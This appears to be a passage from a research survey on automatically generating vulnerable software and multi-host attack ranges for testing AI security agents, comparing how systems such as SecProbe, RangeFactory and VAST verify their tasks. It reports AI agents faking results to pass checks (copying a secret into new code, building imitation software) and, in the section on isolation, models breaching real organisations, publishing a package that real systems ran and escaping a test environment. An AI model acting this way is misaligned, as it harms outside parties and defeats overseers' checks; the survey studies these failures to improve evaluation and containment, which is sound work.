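*SecProbe* generates the program as well as the vulnerability, so it does not need to search for a suitable place to insert the flaw. Its agents research a weakness and plan an application around it. Another agent then writes a secure version, a vulnerable version and a hidden grader that scores any version out of 100. The plan covers both the application and the attacks on it, so it includes how an attacker would reach the flaw.

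A reviewing agent comments on the result, but SecProbe uses fixed rules to decide whether to accept it. The secure version must score exactly 100. The vulnerable version must pass all the tests of normal use and score between 15 and 75. SecProbe also puts four to six security mistakes into the secure version, one at a time, and each must lower the score to 80 or less. A grader that missed one of these mistakes would probably also accept an incomplete repair. If a task breaks a rule, the agents get up to ten rounds to fix it without weakening the tests.

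The published set has 353 tasks in six programming languages, covering 151 categories of weakness. The agent under test receives the vulnerable project and a description of what it should do. It must find and repair at least three flaws without being told where they are, and succeeds only with a score of 100. A typical project has about 1,000 lines of code in 28 files, which is larger than a toy example but far smaller than some of CyberForge's hosts, such as the network analyser Wireshark, which has 5.7 million lines.

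The approaches also differ greatly in cost:

| System | Host software | Share of attempts kept | Approximate cost per item kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith (ordinary bugs) | 128 real projects | 50.1% | $0.03 |
| CyberForge | 80 real projects | 6.4% | $0.42 |
| SecProbe | Written for each task | Not reported | $0.64 |
| GraftyVul | Five small programs | 16% | $17 |

The GraftyVul figure is the average cost of a run, $2.69, times the number of runs, divided by the 212 programs kept. The systems used different models at different prices, so the table can't show which method is inherently cheapest. But even $17 is little compared with the cost of a specialist's time, and GraftyVul's manual inspection probably costs more than its computing.

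### Using results to choose the next task

What most distinguishes SecProbe is that it uses agents' results to decide which tasks to select or generate next. It borrows the method of adaptive exams such as the GRE, in which a candidate's earlier answers determine the later questions. The probability that agent *j* solves task *i* is modelled as

Pr(success) = *σ*(*α*ᵢ(*θ*ⱼ − *β*ᵢ)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

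Here *θ* is the agent's ability and *β* is the task's difficulty. The discrimination, *α*, measures how sharply the task separates agents of similar ability. When ability equals difficulty, the agent has a 50% chance of solving the task.

A task reveals most about an agent when the outcome is most uncertain. If the agent solves the task with probability *p*, the task provides *α*²*p*(1 − *p*) of information. With *α* = 1, this is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but only 0.09 when *p* is 0.9. After each round, SecProbe looks for a level of ability that is common among the agents but poorly covered by the existing tasks, and aims the next tasks at that level. It began with 150 tasks and added 80, 50, 40 and 33 in later rounds.

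This only works if the generator can produce a task of the required difficulty. SecProbe controls difficulty by setting minimum numbers of features such as files, flaws and attack paths. To test these controls, the researchers generated 30 sets of easy, medium and hard tasks, keeping the type of weakness and kind of application the same within each set. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44% of its attempts at the easy tasks, 27% at the medium ones and 13% at the hard ones. In 22 of the 30 sets, the three tasks ranked in the intended order of difficulty. The controls therefore work on average but are unreliable for a single task. The easy tasks are also still fairly hard, which is a problem for measuring weak agents.

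The researchers report that adaptive generation reached a target level of coverage with 244 tasks, against 328 when they generated tasks at random and 346 when they generated them all at once. This comparison favors adaptive generation because the method tries to improve the same coverage measure. A second, fairer experiment used results from six models to build and calibrate the tasks, then tested three other models. Adaptive selection needed 140 tasks to estimate the new models' abilities to within a set error, and random selection needed 181. But this experiment tested only selection from a finished set, so it didn't measure the value of generating tasks adaptively. The errors are also relative to the estimate from all 353 tasks, which may itself be a poor measure of security skill.

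### Comparing models on tasks chosen this way

Raw success rates are misleading when adaptive selection gives agents different tasks. A strong agent given hard tasks and a weak agent given easy ones may both solve about half, so only their estimated abilities are comparable.

SecProbe's main results don't have this problem, because all nine models attempted all 353 tasks. GLM-5.3 scored highest at 28.3%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 26.1%, each in the better of two harnesses (the software that lets a model use tools). The gap of eight tasks is too small to establish which model is better, given a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points on each score. Kimi K3 had the highest average score when partial repairs counted. The overall level of the scores also depends partly on the benchmark's design, because a generator that aims at a chosen difficulty could have made the tasks easier or harder.

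A test set shaped by some models' results may also be unfair to those models or to others. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 models to filter easy examples out of language tests. The tested models' rankings were often unstable and depended heavily on which model had done the filtering. In smaller experiments on questions collected to defeat a particular model, that model's score fell disproportionately.

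SecProbe should be less vulnerable to this, because it looks for tasks with uncertain outcomes rather than simply collecting failures. But six models still influenced which tasks it chose, and the researchers don't report whether using six others would have changed the ranking. The rankings hardly changed when they varied the statistical model, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.98, but that doesn't test the effect of task selection.

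A single ability scale is also a simplification, because it implies that a better agent is more likely to succeed on every task. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) starts from the observation that models can differ systematically in which questions favour them. One agent might be good at memory errors in C and another at access rules in web applications. Their order would then depend on the mix of tasks, which an adaptive generator keeps changing. One of SecProbe's alternative statistical models allowed for such differences between programming languages and between types of weakness, and it produced the 0.98 correlation. The simplification therefore does little harm to the overall ranking of the models SecProbe tested, but it could still hide differences that matter to someone choosing an agent for one kind of work.

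Estimating ability in this way may at least reduce the effect of faulty tasks. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which uses the same kind of statistical model, points out that mislabelled questions may carry less weight if they separate strong and weak language models poorly. For generated tasks, this would help when a grader's errors are roughly random. It would not reveal a task that no agent can solve because the grader rejects correct repairs, since its results would look the same as those of a very hard task.

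## How are single vulnerable services joined into attack paths across several hosts?

To test or train an agent on a whole network attack, a range needs several vulnerable machines that the agent can take over one after another. Designing this path by hand is slow, as AISI found with Zero Energy. Some generators save this work by joining single vulnerable services that already run, usually rebuilt CVEs.

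### Rebuilding known vulnerabilities

A CVE entry alone isn't enough to get the vulnerable software running. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) presents CVE-GENIE, a group of language-model agents that collect the source code, advisories and patch, set up the affected version and write an exploit. They also write a verifier, a script that runs the exploit and prints a flag if it worked. A critic agent checks the setup, exploit and verifier for errors and shortcuts. A common shortcut was to build a simplified imitation of the software when the real program would not install.

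CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 CVEs (51%) published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average cost of $2.77 each. This average seems to include the failures, in which case each success cost about $5.44. All the CVEs affected software with public source code, and the system ran up to three times on each. It reproduced 73% of the CVEs in libraries, 45% in web applications and 18% in desktop applications. The web figure is the most relevant to ranges, because an attacker in a range has to reach the software over a network.

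*CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work differently, among six agents. One gathers information, a second writes the tests and a reference repair, and a third builds the environment. The other three then make these parts work together and confirm that the vulnerability is present, that the repair removes it, and that the finished package works as a whole.

The agent that builds the environment is not allowed to see the tests or the repair, which stops it from faking the result the tests check for. GraftyVul's injection agent faked a result in a similar way when it copied the secret into its new feature. Separating the stages also seems to help. On 31 CVEs, the full system succeeded in 90% of cases, compared with 71% when one agent did the first three stages and 58% when one agent did the last three.

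To check CVE-Factory's quality, Luo and colleagues had it rebuild 215 CVEs that security experts had already rebuilt, then tested each version's repairs in the other version's environment. CVE-Factory's repairs passed the experts' tests 95% of the time. The experts' repairs passed CVE-Factory's tests 96% of the time, excluding cases where Luo and colleagues judged CVE-Factory's tests to be stricter. This is a much better check than asking a model for its opinion, but it covers only CVEs that experts had managed to rebuild. On newer CVEs without an expert version, manual inspection rejected more than a third of CVE-Factory's reported successes.

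The supply of single vulnerable services is still growing. TAILOR, the system in *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reproduced 34 of 79 CVEs that CVE-GENIE had failed to reproduce. It handles web applications separately because many of their flaws can be triggered only once the right accounts and records exist. TAILOR also used newer models, which probably account for part of the gain. On a larger set of 200 CVEs, it failed on 88, 52 of them while building the environment.

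### Why two vulnerable services don't make a path

Suppose a company has a web server that anyone can reach and a database server that accepts connections only from the web server. Each has a known vulnerability with a working exploit. An attacker may still be unable to get from the web server to the database server, for two reasons.

A capability dependency is an ability that the attacker must gain from one attack before the next can begin. For example, if the flaw in the web server only lets the attacker read files, but attacking the database requires running commands on the web server, the path ends at the web server.

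A runtime dependency is a condition that a particular exploit needs to work from its new position. For example, many exploits make the target open a connection back to the attacker. If the company's firewall blocks that connection, the exploit fails even though the attacker can run commands on the web server.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RangeFactory*, measured how much these dependencies matter. They combined vulnerabilities into three-host ranges using four methods, with 200 proposed ranges for each. An agent with instructions for every exploit then tried to complete each attack:

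| How the vulnerabilities were chosen | Environment passed its checks | Attack completed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 88.5% | 4.0% |
| By published descriptions | 91.0% | 13.5% |
| By measured capabilities | 94.0% | 43.5% |
| By measured capabilities and known runtime requirements | 95.0% | 60.0% |

Almost nine in ten of the random combinations started up correctly, but the agent could complete the attack in only one of 25. Checking that every service runs is therefore nearly useless for telling whether a range has an attack path. Some of the failures are due to the agent's limits, since a better attacker might have found a path, but that applies to all four methods and can't explain the differences between them. The largest gain came from measuring what each vulnerability lets an attacker do.

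### How RangeFactory builds a path

RangeFactory begins by attacking each vulnerable environment separately. One agent carries out the exploit and records the steps and any tools or connections it needed. Another agent starts from the access gained and tests what else an attacker could do. For instance, it makes the compromised machine contact a chosen address to find out whether that machine can reach others.

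The system recognises six capabilities: running commands, reading files, writing files, reaching the network from the compromised host, obtaining a credential, and logging in with one. A capability counts only if a test has confirmed it, except for a few that fixed rules infer from others. For example, an attacker who can run commands can also read the files open to the same user, but doesn't necessarily have a password.

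The ranges are based on five network templates. Each template has three layers, such as a public zone, an internal application network and a data network, with an empty slot for one vulnerable service per layer. RangeFactory fills the slots in the order in which an attacker would reach them. A vulnerability *a* can go into slot *s* only if

Σ ⊨ *P*(*a*, *s*)

Here *P*(*a*, *s*) is everything the exploit needs in that position, and Σ is everything the attacker has gained so far: compromised machines, capabilities, credentials and reachable services. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". RangeFactory also checks any runtime requirements it can determine from the template, such as whether the network allows a needed connection. If no vulnerability fits a slot, it goes back and tries a different one in an earlier slot.

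This filtering is necessary because 239 vulnerabilities can fill a three-slot template in more than 13 million ways. RangeFactory takes about 16 minutes to start and attack one range, so trying every combination would take around 400 years of machine time.

Some conflicts appear only once the machines are running together, so as a final test, an agent attacks each finished range from beginning to end. The agent is given the recorded instructions, an hour and up to 300 turns. A separate program checks that the agent reaches a hidden objective on each of the three machines in the right order.

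When an attack fails, a diagnosing agent works out whether the attacker made a mistake or the vulnerabilities conflict. In the trial with 200 proposed ranges, it attributed 77 failures to attacker mistakes. A second attempt with the agent's advice succeeded in 31 of these cases, compared with 14 when the attacker had 100 extra turns but no advice. The agent also found 24 conflicts between vulnerabilities. RangeFactory repeated 21 of them in the next batch when it had no record of them, but only eight when it did.

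The full run produced the following numbers:

| Stage | Started with | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking and measuring single vulnerabilities | 257 environments | 239 usable units | 93.0% |
| Filling the network templates | 23,789 proposals | 1,840 candidate ranges | 7.7% |
| Attacking the whole range | 1,840 candidate ranges | 1,148 validated ranges | 62.4% |

The proposals include partly filled templates, so the 7.7% is not the share of complete ranges that would work. The 1,148 validated ranges contain 287 distinct attack chains, each placed in networks of four sizes. According to these figures, the four versions of a chain always passed or failed together. That would be surprising if an agent had attacked each version independently, and Jiang and colleagues may have kept only the chains that worked in all four networks.

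A rejected range may also be sound. Jiang and colleagues gave 150 of the rejected ranges to a stronger model, Kimi-K3, which completed 12 (8%). At that rate, about 55 of the 692 rejected ranges had a working path that the original model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, could not complete. The loss is small, but the filter probably removes harder ranges more often than easier ones, as the o3 filter in Endless Terminals does.

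Jiang and colleagues also audited 150 randomly chosen ranges that had passed. The vulnerability still behaved as it had in its original environment in 146 of them (97.3%), and the recorded requirements and capabilities matched what happened during the attack in 142 (94.7%). So a few ranges work even though their records are wrong, which matters more to a researcher studying why an attack failed than to one who only wants a score. The audit did not look for unintended routes, and a completed attack can't show that the intended path is the only one.

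### How far agents get along the path

Four models each attacked all 1,148 ranges once, without the recorded instructions. In the main test, they received a map of the network, the services and CVEs on the target machines, and any credentials that they would need:

| Model | Took the entry host | Completed the path | Failed after taking the entry host | Average success at each later host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
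| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 24.5% | 87% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 34.4% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 47.0% | 73% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that 24.5% to 47.0% of the runs that compromised the entry host failed to complete the path, which they call a sustained-compromise gap. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the success rate per host that would produce the observed completion rate over the two remaining hosts. For every model, this rate is higher than its success rate at the entry host, which makes the gap look less remarkable.

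A model that succeeds 87% of the time at each step will fail about a quarter of two-step attacks. The results therefore don't show that agents become less reliable as an attack goes on, but they don't rule it out either, because the runs that got past the entry host were probably the more promising ones. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two explanations would require runs that all start from the same foothold inside the network. The one-hour time limit may also have contributed to the failures, since Kimi-K3's median run lasted 45 minutes.

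The information given to the model affected success much more than depth did. With only the map and the entry address, Kimi-K3's success rate fell from 55.7% to 20.1%, and removing the map as well lowered it to 15.4%. The list of services and CVEs may help because it saves searching, or because a model that sees a CVE number can recall a published exploit. The missing credentials could also explain part of the drop.

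Adding ordinary machines that are not part of the attack had a smaller effect. When the network grew from roughly 7 visible machines to 50, success fell by about 10 percentage points and the agents used 51% to 74% more tool calls. The extra machines mainly make the search longer.

The models' ranking is less certain than the table suggests. Jiang and colleagues treat the 287 chains as the independent tasks and calculate a conservative 95% margin of error of 8 percentage points for each success rate and 16 for the difference between two models. No model leads the next by more than 16 points.

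### Starting from a written request

Other systems start from a description of the desired network. *AgentCyTE* (Rodriguez, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn a plain-English request into a configuration file for CORE, a network emulator. The file specifies the hosts, routers, services, traffic and firewall rules. The vulnerable machines come from Vulhub, a public collection of ready-made environments for known CVEs that RangeFactory also draws on.

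When the models wrote the file in one attempt, 17% to 28% of the results were valid. AgentCyTE raised this to between 84% and 94% by returning the errors to the model. When just asked to fix each error, the model often repeated the same failed edit, so AgentCyTE has it suggest several explanations for the failure and try a different correction for each.

"Valid" here means only that the files passed Rodriguez and colleagues' check against a formal description of CORE's format, so the emulator should be able to load them. They did not check whether an attacker could get through the resulting networks. Checking that a network should load reveals little about whether it has an attack path, since most of RangeFactory's random combinations also started up correctly.

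*ARCeR* (2025) also deploys the range. Its agents look up the range software's documentation while writing the configuration, so the result depends on how good that documentation is. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that ARCeR checks the configuration and the deployment, but not whether the scenario is realistic, which threats it covers, or whether anyone learns from it.

*ScenarioForge* (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026), a later paper by three of AgentCyTE's four developers, addresses part of this problem. It lets the model propose a scenario but accepts only components from a tested catalogue. If an attacker has to go through one machine to reach another, ScenarioForge records this as a dependency. After starting the network, it tests that the permitted connection works. It also tests that connections from forbidden machines fail, because a missing firewall rule would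 let an attacker skip part of the path.

All 226 of its published scenarios passed these checks. In a separate test with 50 requests, ScenarioForge produced a buildable network every time, both with GPT-5.6 and with the smaller open-weight model Qwen3.8. GPT-5.6 on its own produced one for only 41 requests, even with detailed guidance. The catalogue thus seems to matter more than the choice of model, although the test can't distinguish between two models with perfect scores. ScenarioForge's solution script automatically tests some of the generated challenges, but a participant or a separate program has to exploit the vulnerable hosts. Its evidence for a complete attack path is therefore weaker than RangeFactory's.

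### Deriving ranges from constraints

*Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (Skandylas and Asplund, 2026) generates networks from logical constraints instead of using a language model. A designer lists the subsystems that a network must contain and how they relate, such as a group of office computers with their server, a set of small web services, and a login system that the other two depend on. A program called Alloy then searches for every arrangement, up to a chosen size, that satisfies these constraints. It fills in the contents of each subsystem in the same way.

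Every vulnerability in the library has a handwritten description of what an attacker needs beforehand and what the attacker gains. For example, a flaw in the Apache web server requires nothing and gives initial access to the machine. A flaw in sudo, a tool for running commands as another user, requires initial access and gives full control. The generator then adds a storyline using a method from video games, in which the player must find a key before opening a lock. Skandylas and Asplund published 100,000 sample networks and software for running scenarios as a simulation or on virtual machines.

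These statements express the same capability dependencies that RangeFactory measures. A designer can inspect and correct handwritten statements, but someone has to write them for each new vulnerability. In a simulation, an attack does whatever its description specifies, so a wrong description makes the simulation less realistic but doesn't break the path. On virtual machines, the outcome depends on the real software, so a wrong description can break the path.

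Runtime dependencies are the greater difficulty on virtual machines. In RangeFactory's trial, more than half of the combinations failed when runtime requirements were ignored, even though real attacks had confirmed the capabilities. Handwritten statements would have to list every blocked connection and missing tool to avoid this problem, though they may be more accurate than automatic measurements in some cases. A sensible compromise would be to use Alloy to find varied networks and then attack a sample of them from start to finish.

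### New paths through old flaws

The new parts of a RangeFactory range are the combination of vulnerabilities and the network around them, so an agent can't look up a published solution to the whole path. It has to find the next machine, work out how to reach it from the current one, and adapt an exploit to run from there. A single-machine challenge can't test these parts of a network attack.

The vulnerabilities became public between 2010 and 2026, so a model may have memorized them, as with any rebuilt CVE. The 287 chains draw on only 213 vulnerabilities, so if a model trains on some chains, many of the same flaws will appear in others. This overlap matters because Jiang and colleagues also offer 5,541 recorded attacks on these ranges as possible training data.

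All the paths are linear and run through three Linux containers, with no branches, Windows domains or cloud accounts. An agent therefore never has to choose between promising routes or combine findings from separate machines to get further.

Newly generated vulnerabilities could fill the same slots, but most would need adapting. RangeFactory accepts a service only if an attacker can reach it over a network and the compromise can be verified over the network too. Many of CyberForge's flaws cause memory errors when a test harness passes a bad file to a library, and such a crash doesn't by itself give an attacker access to another machine. GraftyVul's transplanted flaws look more suitable because its exploits already read or change a secret in a running program. RangeFactory would still have to test whether those flaws provide anything the next attack can use.

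## How is it checked that a generated vulnerability works as claimed?

A generator makes several claims about each instance: that it contains a certain kind of flaw, that an attacker can reach the flaw, and that the oracle reports success only after a real attack. Any of these can be false even if the service starts and answers requests. Take a made-up staff portal in which an attacker is supposed to read a secret record by tampering with a database query. It could be faulty in five ways:

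1. There is no flaw. The database library cleans the input, so tampering has no effect.
2. The flaw is out of reach. The vulnerable page needs an account that the setup script never created.
3. There is an easier way in. The portal also shows the secret record at an address that needs no login.
4. The oracle is too lenient. It looks for the word "administrator" in the response, and an ordinary error page contains that word.
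5. The mechanism is the wrong one. The portal has no database. It compares the input with a list of expected attacks and returns the record if one matches.

The first two faults make the instance impossible and lower every agent's score. The third and fourth raise scores, which does more damage in RL because training reinforces whatever earned the reward. The fifth is the hardest to notice because agents that know the textbook attack succeed and the others fail, just as they would if the flaw were real.

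### Showing that a solution exists

The most direct check is to solve the instance. Endless Terminals relies on attempts sampled from o3, while unix-ctf and VAST each run their own solution.

A supplied solution may rely on something an outsider couldn't find, because its writer already knew the answer. A successful attempt sampled from o3 rules this out, because o3 wasn't told the answer. Wan reduces the problem with supplied solutions by barring VAST's reference exploits from reading the file that holds the correct answers, but an exploit's writer can still build in a name or a step that the service never reveals.

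Neither method shows that the solution used the flaw. If the portal displays its secret record without a login, a model's attempt and a reference exploit can both succeed by reading it there. In GraftyVul, exploits passed the automatic tests in a similar way when an agent had copied the secret into the new code.

Bradway and colleagues require unix-ctf instances to pass two tests, which together they call a bidirectional contract. A search must find no plain-text flag on the disk, and the recovery script must find a new flag in a fresh directory. The search rules out the easiest unintended solution, and the recovery test removes instances in which the flag is missing or out of reach.

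The search still leaves shortcuts such as looking for the encoded flag. Language models rated how non-trivial the solutions were, giving unix-ctf 3.45 out of 5 and the Endless Terminals reproduction 2.54. This was one of unix-ctf's smaller leads, although the search is meant to make solutions non-trivial. The contract also tests one hiding technique at a time, whereas a training container holds eight. When the generator assembles that container, it records whether each plant script ran without an error, which is weaker evidence than recovering all eight flags again.

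### Comparing with a clean copy

A differential test gives the same input to the vulnerable program and to a clean copy. There are four possible results:

| Vulnerable build | Clean build | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Does not trigger | The planted change introduced a flaw |
| Triggers | Triggers | The project already had a fault, or the input breaks something unrelated |
| Does not trigger | Does not trigger | The change is harmless, the flaw is out of reach, or the input is wrong |
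| Does not trigger | Triggers | The change happened to remove an existing fault |

*CyberForge* accepts only the first result. The second is a real possibility because the host programs are large open-source projects that may contain undiscovered flaws. The two builds differ only in the planted edit, so any repeatable difference in behaviour must be caused by that edit.

The edit may still have caused a different error from the labeled one, so CyberForge's agentic pipeline also checks the error's type and location. The sanitizer's report shows that a memory error occurred, regardless of which error the generator was meant to introduce, but it doesn't show what an attacker could gain from it.

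Luo and colleagues use a version of this test for repair tasks. Their vulnerability test must fail before the repair and pass after it, and a second test, of ordinary functions, must pass both times. A final agent looks for imitated components and leaked answers.

### VAST's four gates

Wan combines several of these ideas into four checks, called gates, and an instance must pass all of them. They are easiest to follow in the service based on pyLoad, whose list of protected settings gets some names wrong:

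1. Normal use works. An ordinary user can read the list of settings, and the response does not contain the secret marker that signals a successful attack.
2. The reference exploit succeeds. It logs in with few privileges, changes a setting that only administrators should control, and has to satisfy the oracle three times out of three.
3. Near misses fail. An unknown setting, one of the wrong names from the protected list, and an empty value all produce errors. Setting an option to the value it already has is allowed but doesn't count as a win.
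4. The patch blocks the exploit. With the repair switched on, the service checks the real name of the setting. The same exploit must now fail, and normal use must still work.

Gates 2 and 4 together amount to a differential test for a web service. Gate 3 adds some evidence about the oracle by showing that a few plausible but wrong requests earn no reward.

A near-miss test is informative only if a correct attack also succeeds on the same service, because a broken service rejects wrong requests too. For the 42 topics with services at every difficulty level, Wan sent each service above the lowest level a request that skipped a required step. The services rejected all 210 requests, and the reference exploits, which included the step, worked on the same builds.

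Repeating the exploit three times is a modest test of reliability. An exploit that depends on timing and works in 80% of attempts will still pass three in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Wan therefore claims only that timing-dependent flaws can be triggered, not that they trigger every time.

This table sets the checks against the five faults:

| Check | No flaw | Out of reach | Easier way in | Lenient oracle | Wrong mechanism |
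|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled attempts | Mostly | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Two-way contract | Yes | Yes | Plain-text flags only | No | No |
| Differential test | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Only with a check of the error's type and place |
| Gate 1: normal use | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Gate 2: reference exploit | Mostly | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Gate 3: near misses | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
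| Gate 4: patch | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |

"Mostly" means the check misses the fault if the solution succeeds by another route. "Partly" means the check detects the fault only for the requests it sends.

### What Wan found by reading the code

VAST originally had 88 topics and 1,597 instances. According to its records, every instance had passed the four gates, but passing was required for inclusion, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. Wan later read, line by line, the code of twelve topics that had extended the collection from ordinary web flaws to job queues, company login systems and the takeover of Linux machines.

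None of the twelve came through unchanged. Wan withdrew seven and kept five under narrower descriptions. The twelve topics accounted for 362 instances, or 23% of the collection. The seven withdrawals were:

| What the topic claimed to contain | What Wan found in the code |
|---|---|
| A flaw in Kerberos, a login system for company networks | A random token and a table to look it up in, with no Kerberos cryptography or protocol |
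| Full control of a Linux machine through its package installer | A search for expected text, followed by a message claiming full control; the only program it could run does nothing |
| Reading a file that only the administrator can open | A copy of the contents kept in memory; the code never opened the file |
| Running an attacker's code hidden in stored data | A harmless function, prepared in advance, that adds one to a counter |
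| Using a leaked login token to run a job | A comparison of two strings, with no signed token and no job |
| Getting past a gateway that misreads web addresses | Real requests between local servers, but a patch that left another way through |
| Confusing a server about which site a request is for | No trace of the newer web protocol it named, and a way to skip the required procedure |

The first five topics lacked the named mechanism. The gateway topic sent real requests, but Wan withdrew it because of its patch. The last topic lacked a protocol, and its procedure could be avoided.

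The five topics that stayed do execute something real, but less than was originally described. In one, an attacker's text passes through a queue and changes a list of approved tools, but no tool ever runs. In another, an attacker uses a stolen password on a second server, but both servers are parts of one program on one machine, so the attacker never moves between hosts.

In the package-installer topic, an instance can pass every gate without its claimed mechanism. A few lines of code that compare text are enough, and the exploit never has to take over the machine. Ordinary requests don't contain the expected text, so they don't produce the secret marker, and the instance passes gate 1. The reference exploit contains the text and gets the marker. The near misses don't satisfy the program's conditions, and with the patch on, the program refuses the exploit too.

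All four gates check only requests and responses. VAST's own code also supplied the flaw, the success message and the patch, so if all three reflect the same mistake, they would still be consistent with each other. CyberForge is better protected against this because other people wrote its host programs and the sanitizer detects the error directly.

An instance of this kind still measures whether an agent knows an attack well enough to write it down, but not whether it can carry the attack out. On a real machine, that includes dealing with commands that fail or behave unexpectedly. The Kerberos topic had already appeared in Wan's difficulty experiments, and 18 recorded attempts had to be removed from the results.

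The other 76 topics have not been checked as closely. An automatic scan confirmed that their source code contains the expected library calls, but not that an attacker's input reaches them. The package-installer topic shows why finding a call is not enough, because it contains a call that runs a program, but the wrong one. The 76 topics probably work as claimed more often than the twelve, because many use real database and template software and less is claimed for them. Wan certifies only that they have the right calls and pass the gates.

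GraftyVul and CVE-Factory, like VAST, needed people to remove faulty instances that had passed the automatic checks. VAST differs mainly in reporting the problem more openly. Anyone using a generated set should therefore want to know how many of its instances a person has read. A modest sample can be enough to reveal faults. If 10% of the instances are faulty, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one of them (1 − 0.9³⁰). The sample should be of families rather than individual instances, because instances of one family share most of their code and usually its faults.

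### What no gate can show

A reference exploit needs to work only once to show that an instance is solvable. The claims that a patch is complete, or that there is no easier solution, concern every possible attack. Write *S*(*b*, *x*) = 1 if the sequence of actions *x* satisfies the oracle on build *b*. For a particular exploit *e*, gates 2 and 4 show that

*S*(vulnerable, *e*) = 1 and *S*(patched, *e*) = 0

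A complete patch requires *S*(patched, *x*) = 0 for every *x*. More tests can disprove this but never prove it.

In VAST's gateway topic, for example, the patch stopped the reference exploit, which disguised a web address by encoding it. Wan predicts from reading the code that a similar address written plainly would still get through, but did not run that attack.

Experts also write incomplete patches. In one case that Luo and colleagues examined, the expert patch handled Unix-style file paths but not Windows-style ones. In another, it protected one type of database but left a second exposed. When the researchers ran their own tests on the expert patches, 55% passed, and they attributed 16% to their tests demanding stricter security. The paper calls the 16% a share of the failures, but it is almost certainly a share of all cases, because it adds up to exactly 100% with the passes and the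 other group of failures. The 16% also depends on the researchers' judgement of their own tests, but the individual examples are convincing.

An incomplete reference patch matters most when the agent's task is to repair the software, because an oracle built around that patch may accept an equally incomplete repair. Luo and colleagues found that some tests, including ones written by experts, make the opposite error and reject valid repairs that differ from the expected one. SecProbe's check with planted mistakes reduces the risk of accepting incomplete repairs, but it covers only a handful of mistakes per task.

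A developer could look for unintended solutions by letting agents attack the patched build. Any successful attack must come from an incomplete patch, a second flaw or a lenient oracle. This would take model time, and it would miss shortcuts that still use the planted flaw, such as the skipped procedure in the last of Wan's withdrawn topics. Someone has to read the records of successful attacks to find those shortcuts. RangeFactory read such records in its audit, but only to confirm the intended path.

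### Keeping the environment closed

An unintended route can also lead out of the test environment. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during capture-the-flag evaluations run by Irregular, a testing company. A generator that builds networks could produce the same leak many times.

*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which this had happened. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the test systems connected, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). The earliest case dated from April, and nobody noticed until Anthropic started reading transcripts in July.

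Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) describes how invented names contributed to the breaches. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real internet domain. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get into the simulated company and broke into the real one. In another, a fictional document mentioned a software package that didn't exist. Claude Mythos 5 published a package under that name, and 15 real systems ran it. A generator may invent thousands of such names, so it should use domain names reserved for examples and provide its own package source inside the test network.

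In two of the three incidents, the model looked elsewhere after failing to reach its intended target. One was the Opus case. In the other, according to Hamit, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 online targets and broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system was real. An instance whose flaw cannot be reached puts every agent in the same position, so checking that instances are solvable is also a safety measure.

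Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fairly describes the open connection, but it is less convincing for the runs in which Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the company was probably real.

A generator can test isolation by trying to connect to an outside address from every machine and accepting the network only if every attempt fails. ScenarioForge already tests forbidden connections within a network this way. Such a test would find a misconfiguration like Irregular's, but not an unknown flaw in the isolation itself, like the one OpenAI's models had used shortly before to escape from a test environment. Developers also need to monitor what agents do during a run.

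VAST's isolation is fairly light. Wan explains that 1,230 of its 1,387 remaining instances run as Python programs, with a guard that stops Python from connecting to other machines. The guard is not an operating-system firewall, so it doesn't cover other software. The other 157 instances run in containers that accept connections only from the host machine, but no special network rule blocks their outgoing connections. Agents can do little harm directly, because their tools only send web requests to the service and compute signatures. The greater risk is that an agent gains control of a vulnerable service and uses it to connect elsewhere.

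Isolation also keeps an agent from raising its score by looking up the repair it is supposed to work out. CyberForge records its training attempts in containers with no network access and no copy of the reference patch.

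## Do generated vulnerabilities repeat a few templates?

Every large generated set repeats itself, but how much depends on what one counts. VAST, for example, has 1,387 instances but only 72 families of flaw, so quoting the number of instances makes it sound more varied. Three projects publish enough detail to trace the count from raw material to distinct mechanisms. The last column of the table shows RangeBench, the set of ranges that RangeFactory produced.

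| What is counted | VAST | unix-ctf | RangeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw material | 37,990 public records | 750 attempts by a model | 257 vulnerable environments |
| Everything that runs | 1,387 instances | 656 pairs of scripts | 1,148 ranges |
| After merging close copies | 81 topics | 441 variants | 287 attack chains |
| Distinct flaws or techniques | 72 families | 155 techniques | 213 vulnerabilities |
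| Coarsest grouping | 62 families | 16 areas | 5 network templates |

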